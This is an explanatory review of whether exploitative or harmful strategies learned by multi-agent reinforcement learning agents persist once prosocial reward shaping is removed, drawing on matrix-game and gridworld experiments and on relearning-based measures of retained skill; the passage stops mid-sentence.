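# Whether harm-seeking strategies persist after prosocial reward shaping is removed

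## What it means to remove a shaped reward, and how persistence is measured

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that brought more reward more likely. The learned rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does is called a policy. When several agents share an environment, one can often earn more by hurting another. To prevent this, a designer can add a term to the agent's reward that rises with the others' welfare or falls when the agent harms them. This is called prosocial reward shaping. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) note in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* that it has a decent record of promoting cooperation. A separate question is what happens to the harmful behavior if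 the designer later removes the term.

Suppose two agents gather apples on a grid, and each can fire a beam that knocks the other out for a few seconds. One agent, rewarded only for its own apples, learns to fire at its rival whenever apples run short. The designer then adds a penalty for every hit, and after more training the agent stops firing. If the designer later removes the penalty, does the agent start firing again, and if so, does it start at once or only after relearning the behavior? The agent may have stopped because of erasure, where training destroyed whatever in the network produced the firing, so the agent would have to learn it again, or because of suppression, where all of that remains but the agent no longer uses it.

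### Skill and disposition

A skill is the ability to carry out a behavior, whether or not the agent uses it. A disposition is the tendency to use a skill in a given kind of situation. The penalty in the apple game changed the agent's disposition, but whether it also changed the agent's skill at lining up a shot is unknown.

People who evaluate AI systems make the same distinction in different terms. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) separates capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar capabilities differed predictably in performance when their propensities differed.

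Skill is especially hard to measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Experimenters can't ask a gridworld agent to try, so they have to give it an incentive, usually by rewarding the behavior, and that reward also teaches the behavior. Most of the controls described below are meant to address this problem.

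### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a weight on the other's payoff

The effect of shaping can be calculated exactly in a two-player game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. Willis and colleagues use the same payoffs as Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*: each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The designer can then add an intrinsic reward, which is a term computed for the agent on top of the game's own payoff. Here, that term is the other player's payoff times a weight w.

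| Agent's choice | Other's choice | Agent's payoff | Other's payoff | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3w |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 4w |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 3 + 3w exceeds 4, so when w is above 1/3. Against a defector, it is better when 4w exceeds 1 + w, which again means w above 1/3. The thresholds match because, as Willis and colleagues explain, defecting earns a player 1 point and cooperating gives the other player 3, whatever the other player does. An agent that values the other's points at more than a third of its own should therefore always cooperate. Below that threshold, shaping changes the reward but not the best choice, so with w set to 0.3, defection is still the best choice.

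Published thresholds for this game look inconsistent until one converts them.

- Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, weigh the agent's own reward by 1 − α and its partner's by α, which puts the threshold at α = 1/4.
- Willis and colleagues let each player keep a share s of its reward and pass on the rest; cooperation wins once s falls below 3/4.
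- *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) adds a fraction of everyone's total payoff to each player's own, and its formula gives 1/2 here.

All of these amount to w = 1/3, but this agreement depends on adding payoffs directly. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, take logarithms first. Adding one point to every payoff avoids the logarithm of 0, which is undefined, and leaves the 1/3 threshold unchanged. With the raised payoffs, their formula makes mutual cooperation stable from a weight of about 0.16.

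When the shaping term is removed (w = 0), the comparisons go back to 4 against 3 and 1 against 0, and defection is again the best choice. The reward no longer reflects the shaped period, so any lasting effect must be in the network. In the game just described, the learners that Baumann and colleagues trained went back to defecting after an outside "planning agent" stopped handing out incentives, as the payoffs would lead one to expect.

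Defection here is exploitation, which means gaining at another's expense, with the harm as a by-product. It cannot be spite, which means lowering another's payoff at a loss to oneself and with no later gain, because defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma always earns the defector more than cooperating would. A selfish agent and a malicious one would therefore both defect, and telling them apart requires a game in which harming the other player lowers the agent's own payoff. In one of Baumann and colleagues' examples of Chicken, if the other player defects, cooperating earns the agent 1 and the other player 4, while defecting leaves both with 0. An agent that defects there in a single round, knowing the other player will defect, gives up 1 point to deprive the other of 4. On the w scale, only an agent with a weight below −1/4 would want to do that.

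### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Much of the theory of reward shaping concerns a kind of added reward that cannot do what prosocial shaping is for. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to speed up learning without changing what the agent ought to learn. Their answer was potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for moving from s to s′ the amount

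$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards count for less. Added up over a whole run, nearly everything cancels: the agent collects a state's potential on arrival and pays it back on leaving. What remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same constant, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other added reward may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment.

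*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the result to several agents. In that setting, potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves the converse for that setting too.

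The guarantee covers which equilibria exist but not which one the agents find, as Devlin and Kudenko's experiment shows. Two learners could take a safe reward of 9 or try to match each other's action, for a reward of 10 if they matched and −10 if they didn't. Unshaped pairs settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A helpful potential raised that to 100%, and a misleading one, which was highest at the mismatch, lowered it to 0%. Even with the misleading potential, the agents settled on the safe option, because mismatching was never an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when the experimenters gave a plain bonus for entering the mismatch state and deducted nothing on leaving.

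Prosocial shaping works like the plain bonus because it is meant to change which policy is best. Suppose the designer of the apple game wrote the penalty in potential form, with a low potential for states in which the rival is down. The agent would lose reward when it knocked its rival out and get that reward back, adjusted for discounting, when the rival stood up. If firing was the best policy before, it would still be the best policy, so a penalty meant to stop the firing must be one that the agent does not get back.

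Removing a potential-based reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so an agent that carries on as before is still acting optimally. Removing a prosocial reward above the threshold changes the best policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma from cooperation to defection, so an agent that keeps cooperating earns less than it could. The Stag Hunt is an intermediate case because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, though a risky one to attempt. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that prosocial reward widens the range of starting beliefs from which learners end up cooperating in this game. Once both players cooperate, neither gains by defecting, with or without the extra reward, so lasting cooperation in such a game is not evidence that the agents have changed in any deeper way.

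### Three things called removal

"We removed the reward" can describe three different experiments.

One way to remove a shaped reward is to switch it off and freeze the policy, so that its weights no longer change. For most agents, this has no effect on behavior. In Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, the reward is used only to update the estimates, not to pick the action. Once the updates stop, the reward can't affect behavior. An agent that had stopped firing will still not fire, so the test can't show whether its restraint is robust. The exception is an agent that receives the reward as an input, such as one that observes its last reward along with the screen, or a language model whose prompt includes its score so far. Removing the reward changes what such an agent observes, so it may well act differently.

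One way to remove a shaped reward is to continue training the agent on a different reward. This changes the weights, so harm can return because the agent relearns it. Under a selfish reward, the agent's reward is its own payoff, whatever the other agent gets. Under a zero-sum reward, one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss (w = −1 in the terms used above). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting beats cooperating by 1 point under selfish reward and by 4 under zero-sum reward. In the Chicken example, the zero-sum agent will give up one point of its own game payoff to make the other lose four, so the new reward trains behavior that would count as spite under the game's own payoffs. Harm that returns under selfish reward is therefore better evidence that something persisted from earlier training than harm that returns under zero-sum reward, which would train almost any agent to harm.

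Persistence is also harder to measure when an agent's partner is still learning. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that when one agent's policy improves, the environment effectively changes for the others. If both apple gatherers resume training together, one may start firing because the other did. Holding the partner's policy fixed avoids this.

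An experimenter can keep the weights fixed and change only the situation, for example by telling a language model that only its own points now count, swapping a familiar partner for a stranger, or giving the agent a different role. No learning takes place, beyond whatever the model does with the text in front of it, so any competent attack that appears must draw on a skill the network already had. The agent's disposition to use that skill depended on the circumstances. If the agent stays peaceful, that is much weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because a different change might have triggered an attack. Harm can also rise without a change of disposition. An agent that has always fired down an empty left-hand corridor, for example, will score hits as soon as it gets a partner who walks there.

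### Measuring what came back

The simplest measure is the rate of harm immediately after removal, before any further training, such as hits per episode or the share of rounds in which the agent defects. A high rate under changed circumstances means that the disposition to harm was there all along, but a rate of zero doesn't show whether the agent is able to cause harm.

To measure how much of the skill remains, experimenters retrain the agent on the old reward and time how long the behavior takes to return. The idea comes from research on human memory, which found that people relearn material faster than they first learned it, even when they can no longer recall it. Researchers who try to make networks forget particular data now use relearning time as a test. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes both relearning time and a ratio based on it, the Anamnesis Index, which is near 1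 if the model has forgotten the data and far below 1 if information remains.

A relearning time means nothing alone. Suppose an experimenter trains three apple gatherers on selfish reward and counts the episodes until each fires at 90% of the rate at which an ordinary selfish agent levels off. These numbers are invented:

| What the agent had learned before | Episodes until firing reaches the mark | Relative to a fresh network |
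|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh network) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Prosocial reward from its first episode | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| Selfish reward, then prosocial reward | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The agent that once attacked needs 90% less training than the fresh network (1,000 episodes instead of 10,000). The agent that never attacked needs 40% less (6,000 episodes), because it already knows how to walk around and find apples. The saving due to earlier practice at attacking is therefore 5,000 episodes, the difference between the two previously trained agents. If both had needed 6,000 episodes, there would be no evidence that the attacking skill had survived, even though both learned faster than the fresh network.

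The fresh network is also the never-shaped control, an agent that trains on selfish reward throughout. It provides the 90% mark and lets an experimenter check whether selfish agents fire in this version of the game. If apples are so plentiful that selfish agents don't fire, an agent that stays peaceful after the penalty is removed is responding to the abundance of apples, and an experimenter without the control would wrongly credit the shaping.

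The middle row matters for another reason. Many experiments apply prosocial reward from the first step of training, and an agent with that history may never have had a harmful skill to lose. If it stays peaceful after removal, nothing has been erased. If it turns violent, it may be learning violence for the first time. Only an agent that demonstrably attacked before the shaping began can settle whether shaping removes a skill. (Language models are harder to place. Their initial training covers so much human writing that a model may have picked up the skill of exploiting people before anyone shaped anything.)

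*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) shows how much difference careful controls make. It studies invented facts, not harmful behavior, but its design also applies here. Zhou taught a small language model some of 576 made-up facts. For other facts, the model saw the names and possible answers but never saw them paired, and for a third group it learned a wrong answer. Zhou then trained the model on unrelated facts, which made it partly forget what it had learned, and measured how quickly it relearned. The model relearned facts it had been taught faster than it learned facts it had seen only in pieces, and having learned a wrong answer did not speed up learning. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen in any form, a real but modest saving. The one training recipe that caused almost complete forgetting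 also ruined the model, so Zhou discarded that comparison.

Results also vary with the content being unlearned. *UNO* (2025) reports relearning tests on image generators that had undergone unlearning, comparing each with a control retrained without the unwanted images. The unlearned models recovered less than the control on handwritten digits, but all of them recovered more on celebrity faces. A model's behavior right after unlearning did not predict whether it would recover more or less than the control.

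Slow relearning can also result from lack of practice. An agent has to attack to learn that attacking is rewarded, and one that has almost stopped gets almost no practice. The learners in Baumann and colleagues' games show how strong this effect can be. Each has a single adjustable number that sets its probability p of defecting, and the size of its learning step is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at one defection in a hundred, so the learner starts back some 25 times more slowly. It is slow only because p is near one end of its range, since such a simple agent has no hidden skill to erase. If a reformed attacker takes longer than a fresh network to start firing, lack of practice may be the reason, and an experimenter can check this before concluding that the skill was erased by forcing a few exploratory shots in both.

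The remaining measure is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in the network's internal activity. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that probes often recover old tasks that a network's outputs no longer solve. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found internal representations intact long after the matching behavior had gone. Probes have the advantage of not retraining the network, but they can't show whether it has the skill to act on the information, let alone the disposition to do so. A probe might detect with perfect accuracy that a rival is in the apple gatherer's line of fire, and the agent might be using that same information to avoid shooting.

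## Matrix games in which the outside incentive is switched off

Baumann and colleagues switched off an incentive for learners so simple that one can work out on paper what should happen next. Each learner's one adjustable number, θ, sets its probability p of cooperating:

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}}.$$

The learner observes nothing and remembers nothing about earlier rounds. After each episode, which is one round of the game, θ moves a small step in whichever direction raises the learner's own expected payoff. Both learners start out cooperating a quarter of the time, and they play one of three games:

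| Game | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate against a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player may defect out of greed (to get 4 points instead of 3) or out of fear (to get 1 instead of 0). Only the greed motive exists in Chicken, and only the fear motive exists in Stag Hunt. This Chicken is milder than the version described earlier because a player who cooperates with a defector still gets 2.

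The incentive comes from a planning agent, a small neural network that sees both choices and then pays or fines each learner up to 3 points. Its goal is to maximize the learners' total payoff from the game, and its own payments don't count towards that total. This makes its job awkward. Changing a payment does nothing for the total in the current round and matters only through what the learners do afterwards. So the planner looks one learning step ahead. For each learner i, it works out how a change in its own parameters would alter the learner's next step, and multiplies that by how much the step would alter the total:

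$$\text{planner's update} \;\propto\; \sum_i \frac{\partial\,(\text{next step of } \theta_i)}{\partial\,(\text{planner's parameters})} \times \frac{\partial\,(\text{total payoff})}{\partial\,\theta_i}.$$

A small charge on its spending discourages waste.

Baumann and colleagues ran each game for 4,000 episodes with the planner, then turned it off and ran another 4,000. As a control, they also ran 4,000 episodes with no planner. The table gives the probability that both learners cooperate at the end of each phase, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

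| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never any planner | 0.004% (0.001) | 3.7% (1.3) | 0.004% (0.002) |
| Planner on | 98.7% (0.1) | 99.0% (0.1) | 99.1% (0.1) |
| Planner switched off | 0.48% (0.4) | 53.8% (29.4) | 99.6% (0.0) |

With the planner on, the learners' behavior looks the same in all three games. Once it is off, cooperation collapses in one game, partly survives in another and rises slightly in the third.

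### A fine that nobody pays

Falling spending is poor evidence that the learners no longer need the incentive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner's spending had almost stopped before the switch-off. Early on, when cooperation was rare, the planner rewarded it. When cooperation became common, fining the few defections required less spending, so the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on fines. As defections dwindled, the total amount fined fell towards zero. The fines still kept the learners cooperating, because a learner that defected more often would have been fined more often.

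*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a more limited planner, one that can pay learners but never fine them. In the long run, these learners do at least about as well as the best single strategy in hindsight. The paper proves that no fixed total budget is enough if play goes on long enough, but that the average payment per round can shrink to zero when the target is a Nash equilibrium. It also cites an older result that only Nash equilibria can be sustained without payments actually being made. Mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, so a planner limited to payments would have to keep paying to sustain it.

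### Working out what should happen

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q. Write a(q) for the payoff a learner expects from cooperating minus the payoff it expects from defecting. Raising p by a small amount raises the learner's expected payoff by a(q) times that amount, and raising θ by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount. The learning step is the product of the two, scaled by a step size η:

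$$\Delta\theta = \eta\; p(1-p)\; a(q).$$

The factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so the sign of a(q) alone decides whether cooperation grows or shrinks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a(q) is always −1, because defecting earns 1 point more whatever the partner does. In Chicken, cooperating earns 3q + 2(1 − q) on average and defecting earns 3.5q + (1 − q), which leaves a difference of 1 − 1.5q. The table adds Stag Hunt, worked out in the same way:

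| Game | a(q) | At the start (q = 0.25) | At switch-off (q ≈ 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Chicken | 1 − 1.5q | about +0.6 | about −0.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 2q − 1 | −0.5 | about +1 |

In Stag Hunt the sign flips at q = 1/2. Learners that start out cooperating a quarter of the time end up in mutual defection, but if both cooperate more than half the time, they move towards mutual cooperation without help. The planner therefore only had to get both learners past the halfway mark, and mutual cooperation rose from 99.1% to 99.6% after it was switched off. One variant of the experiment shows that the outcome is all-or-nothing. When Baumann and colleagues allowed the planner only to move points from one learner to the other, mutual cooperation in Stag Hunt averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 45.3, which is almost exactly what seven runs at 99% and three at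 zero would give.

In Chicken, the best response switches in the opposite direction, at q = 2/3. A learner does better to defect against a partner that usually cooperates and to cooperate with one that usually defects. When both cooperate 99% of the time, each has a reason to defect more, until one's cooperation rate falls below two thirds and its partner does best to cooperate. Any small difference between the two then grows, and the pair moves toward one always defecting and the other always cooperating. The never-steered pairs ended up roughly there, with a total payoff of 5.44, compared with 5.5 for one defector and one cooperator. The 53.8% after switch-off probably reflects pairs still moving toward that outcome, which is consistent with the huge spread between runs. It would be a mistake to report it as "half the cooperation persisted".

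In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the better choice whatever the partner does, so it should always win out. By the end it nearly had, with mutual cooperation at 0.48%. The total payoff in this game equals 2 plus twice the sum of the two learners' probabilities of cooperating. It averaged 2.60 after switch-off, so the average learner still cooperated 15% of the time, compared with 0.6% for learners that never had a planner. If both learners in every pair had cooperated 15% of the time, mutual cooperation would have been about 2%. The lower figure implies that in some pairs one learner had gone back to defecting well before the other and was exploiting it.

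### Slow at first, then fast

Learners can lag even though the payoffs change at once because of the lack of practice described earlier, which affects behavior more than the factor p(1 − p) alone suggests. That factor slows changes in θ, and it applies again when a change in θ is converted into a change in p. At switch-off, each learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated about 99.35% of the time, and at that point p moves about 1,500 times more slowly than at p = 0.5.

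Adding up the steps gives the shape of the whole decline. On the way from 99.35% down to 50%, the learner spends 92% of the time above 90%. It then falls from 90% to 10% in less than a fifth of the time it took to get from 99.35% to 90%. A researcher who checked halfway to even odds would find the learner cooperating 98.6% of the time, and could easily conclude that the cooperation had stuck. (The formula is a guide to shape only. With the step size of 0.01 that Baumann and colleagues state, it would take some 16,000 episodes to reach even odds, and the actual learners had gone well past that within 4,000.)

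The slow start comes from the learning algorithm, as Hennes, Morrill and colleagues showed with a different game in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019). Their learner played matching pennies, winning when it matched its opponent, which played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner used a softmax policy gradient, a common method that, like the rule above, scales each action's update by how often the learner already takes that action. It was slow to switch to tails because it had almost stopped playing tails. When Hennes and colleagues removed the scaling factor, the learner adapted quickly to changing rewards. Without the factor p(1 − p), a learner like Baumann and colleagues' would get from 99.35% to even odds about thirty times sooner after the same shaping.

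Other algorithms can also be slow to adapt when payoffs change. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) changed the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors every 3,000 iterations. Two learners from the replicator family, which adjusts each action's probability in proportion to its current value, slowed down markedly after a change. One of them was Hedge, which Hennes and colleagues had used as their example of quick adaptation. A learner with a different update rule adjusted quickly.

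### When the payoffs allow cooperation to last

The collapse in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the learners having no memory. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied Q-learners that can condition their choice on what both players did in the previous round. Constant defection is still an equilibrium for them, but there are also two cooperative ones. One is "win-stay, lose-shift", where a player cooperates if both made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. With Baumann and colleagues' payoffs, a player who cheats on such a partner gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3). In the next round both defect, so the cheater loses 2 points (1 instead of 3), and then cooperation resumes. Leaving random exploration aside, cheating loses more than it gains if the next round counts for more than half as much as this one. Meylahn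 and Schäfer found that, for suitable payoffs and learning settings, the learners could spend most of their time in cooperative strategies even though they never stopped exploring. Their study had no planner, so it shows only that a pair with memory would have a cooperative equilibrium to remain in after being steered there.

Harm can also return while the incentive is still running. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested a method in which each agent learns how much reward to give the other for cooperating. The method produced high cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma but lost it when they rescaled the payoffs, even though the payoffs kept the same order and the game was still a Prisoner's Dilemma. An incentive that offsets a temptation of 1 point won't offset a temptation of 10. The weight w from the previous section doesn't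 have this weakness, because rescaling multiplies both agents' payoffs by the same factor and leaves the threshold at 1/3.

*Data sharing games* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2021) models a citizen who sells personal data and a company that buys it. Each can cooperate by dealing honestly, or cheat. They earn 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 6 and the other earns 0. A regulator taxes both players' earnings at a rate of up to one half, which it learns by trial and error, and splits the revenue evenly between them. For the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, it also pays both players a bonus whenever both cooperate. The players went on cooperating after the bonus stopped. When Gallego and colleagues repeated the experiment without the tax, cooperation failed and the average payoff declined, even with large bonuses.

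Cooperation persisted after Gallego and colleagues withdrew the bonus, but they left the tax in place, and the tax also rewards cooperation. At a tax rate x, each player ends up with 1 − x/2 of its own earnings and x/2 of the other's, which amounts to giving weight to the other's payoff. When x exceeds 1/3, cheating an honest partner earns 6 − 3x, which is less than the 5 earned by being honest, and being honest with a cheat earns 3x, which is more than the 1 earned by cheating. Honesty is then the better choice whatever the other player does, even without a bonus. The regulator was free to set a rate above 1/3.

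Two further points weaken the comparison. First, players who had the tax but never the bonus reached an average payoff of only about 3, so the learned tax alone did not produce full cooperation within 1,000 rounds. Second, 500 rounds may be too short a test, because these players also learn by policy gradient. If the tax rate was slightly too low, their cooperation could have been in the long, nearly flat part of its decline when the experiment ended.

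### Gifts that disappear by themselves

In Stag Hunt, temporary help is enough if it gets both players past the tipping point, and the players can provide that help themselves. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let players give each other part of their own reward. If both players hunt, each gets 2 points. A player who forages for mushrooms gets 1 point whatever the other does, and a player who hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10 points, depending on the version. With any action, a player can also give the other player 10 points.

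Giving a gift takes 10 points from the giver and returns nothing in a single round, so a selfish player always scores higher by not giving. Wang and colleagues proved that no pure equilibrium of the game therefore includes gifts, and in a run that began with frequent gifts, the learners gradually stopped giving. Until then, gifts make hunting less risky. In the version where a lone hunter loses 6 points, one who receives a gift still comes out 4 points ahead.

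Wang and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-networks (Q-learners that store their estimates in a neural network) from 1,024 random starting points in each version. The table gives the share of pairs that ended up hunting together. The second column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how likely the partner must be to hunt for hunting to be the better choice when nobody gives gifts.

| Loss from hunting alone | Hunting pays if the partner hunts more than | Without gifts | With gifts |
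|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% of the time | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 87.5% of the time | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 91.7% of the time | 0.0% | 19.0% |

When hunting was very risky, no pairs settled on hunting without gifts. With gifts, about one pair in five did at best, and the rest settled on foraging. When the risk was low, gifts made results slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder. The pairs that settled on hunting had no reason to stop when the gifts ran out, because hunting with a partner who also hunts gives a reward of 2, while foraging gives 1.

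This is called hysteresis, meaning that the state of a system depends on its past as well as on present conditions. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, showed mathematically that gradually taxing players and then gradually removing the taxes can move them from a poor equilibrium to one that is better for everyone. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, did something similar by changing how randomly one player chooses. In their example, two players want to match each other's action, and the first player starts out choosing option A 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues raise that player's randomness until only one equilibrium is left, then return it to its original level. The first player then chooses A 99.7% of the time, which is better for that player but worse for its partner. Both results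 require a game with at least two equilibria. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, so for learners without memory, no temporary tax, whatever its timing, can produce cooperation that lasts after the tax ends.

### Punishment that becomes more expensive

Hysteresis can preserve harm as well as cooperation. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbors. Each player sees the number of cooperators among itself and its neighbors. A cooperator has a 20% chance of punishing all neighboring defectors. Each punishment takes a fixed penalty from the defector and also lowers the cooperator's own payoff. Without punishment, about 47% of players cooperate.

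Zhao and colleagues set a heavy penalty, then raised the cost of punishing step by step from 0 to 1 and lowered it again. As the cost rose, most players kept cooperating until it passed a critical value, and then cooperation fell to nearly zero. As the cost came back down, cooperation returned only when the cost was considerably below that value. Over a range in between, a population with the same rules and costs would mostly cooperate if the cost had been low before, and mostly defect if it had been high.

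The learners' estimates show why. In one run within this range, players came to prefer cooperating when they counted at least two cooperators nearby, including themselves, and defecting otherwise. A compact cluster of cooperators can therefore sustain itself and spread, while a lone cooperator among defectors switches to defecting. Once the clusters are gone, lowering the cost of punishing again doesn't immediately bring them back. If a designer weakens a prosocial incentive for a while and then restores it, the exploitation that appeared in the meantime may continue. The experiment varied the cost of punishing but never switched punishment off, so the 47% comes from separate runs and doesn't show what a population used to punishment would do without it.

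### Why these games cannot settle the question of skill

Defecting in a matrix game takes no skill, and a learner with one parameter retains nothing of its past except the current value of θ. The distinction between suppressing defection and erasing it therefore hardly applies. The games isolate the part of persistence that comes from payoffs and partners. Depending on these, cooperation after the same treatment ranged from 0.48% to 99.6%.

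All the harm in these experiments is also exploitation. Stag Hunt allows spite, since a player who defects against a partner who is sure to cooperate loses 1 point and makes the partner lose 3. The learners almost stopped doing this, with or without the planner, but they could hardly have done otherwise, because their learning rule follows only their own payoff. The punishing cooperators on the grid do give up some of their own payoff to hurt others, but Zhao and colleagues programmed them to do so with a fixed probability, so no player learns or could unlearn it.

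The 99% reached with the planner on is partly due to how simple the learners are, since the planner knew their exact expected payoffs. When it had to estimate these from play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached only 61.3%, and the planner handed out more than four times as much per round. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) also tested the planner on neural networks in the Coin Game, where two agents walk around a 3-by-3 grid picking up red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but taking one of the other agent's color makes the other agent lose 2. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, cooperation rose somewhat above the level of agents that grab everything, but it varied widely from run to run and never became complete. In one run, an agent did worse than it would have if both had grabbed every coin. Because these networks had to learn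 how to play, they could perhaps also have forgotten what they learned, but they never cooperated steadily enough under the planner for its removal to be a useful test.

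## Gridworld agents that can attack one another

To shoot a rival in a gridworld, an agent has to find it, line up with it and fire before it moves away. A network learns this skill gradually and could forget it, so prosocial shaping might remove the skill as well as the disposition to use it.

### Gathering, where a hit removes the rival

The apple game described earlier is a simplified form of Gathering, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed delay. A player hit twice by the beam is "tagged" and drops out of the game for a set time. Tagging earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while, which makes harm in Gathering exploitation.

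Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-networks on selfish reward for 40 million steps. They measured aggressiveness by how often agents fired their beams while both were in the game. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a tagged rival stayed out for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When firing rates changed later, they almost always rose.

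Tagging a rival benefits the shooter only after a delay, because the shooter spends time aiming and makes up for it later by collecting apples undisturbed. Agents became more aggressive when their discount factor gave later rewards more weight. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, removing a rival gained nothing, and even the agents that gave later rewards more weight did not learn to attack.

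Leibo and colleagues also compared two network sizes, and in Gathering the larger one produced more aggressive agents. They attribute this to aiming, which depends on where the rival is, whereas an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival. This result does not extend to harm in general. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. The larger network made agents more cooperative in that game because hunting together was harder to learn.

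Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less. Leibo and colleagues think the extra experience helped agents more with dodging than with aiming. Anyone testing for persistence in such a game should therefore count shots as well as hits, since hits can fall because targets got better at dodging.

Gathering suits a test of relearning because a network can keep or lose the ability to aim. Its learners also get some practice at firing even after they stop choosing to. At the end of training, they still picked at random from eight actions a tenth of the time, which comes to about 12 random shots in a 1,000-step episode. These shots would rarely hit the same agent twice, but a former attacker would still get more practice than a policy-gradient learner that had almost stopped firing.

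### Harvest and Cleanup, where a hit costs the shooter

Much of the later work uses two five-player games that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues describe in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are left nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 5% with at least three apples within two squares, 0.5% with one, and zero with none, so stripping a patch destroys it for everybody. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. The obvious ways to exploit others, overharvesting in Harvest and leaving the cleaning to others in Cleanup, don't require a weapon.

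Both games have a beam, but it works differently from the one in Gathering. A hit takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, and the target stays in the game. Hughes and colleagues don't penalize a miss. The shooter gains only if the target changes its behavior afterwards, for example by leaving more apples, and otherwise the hit is spite.

If w is the weight the shooter's reward gives to the other agent's payoff, a hit changes that reward by −1 − 50w, which is a loss for any w above −0.02. A purely selfish agent (w = 0) loses 1 point per hit, and a zero-sum agent (w = −1) gains 49.

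Some versions of Harvest use a beam that stuns instead, so results about the beam depend on the version used. In a two-agent version with a stunning beam, Altmann and colleagues found that agents that never stunned each other and sometimes waited for apples to regrow averaged about 0.3 points per step each, compared with about 0.06 for agents that stunned each other and harvested everything.

### Selfish agents give up the fining beam

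McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained both selfish and shaped populations with the fining beam in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. Their shaping uses social value orientation, a concept from psychology for how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. They express the division of reward as an angle,

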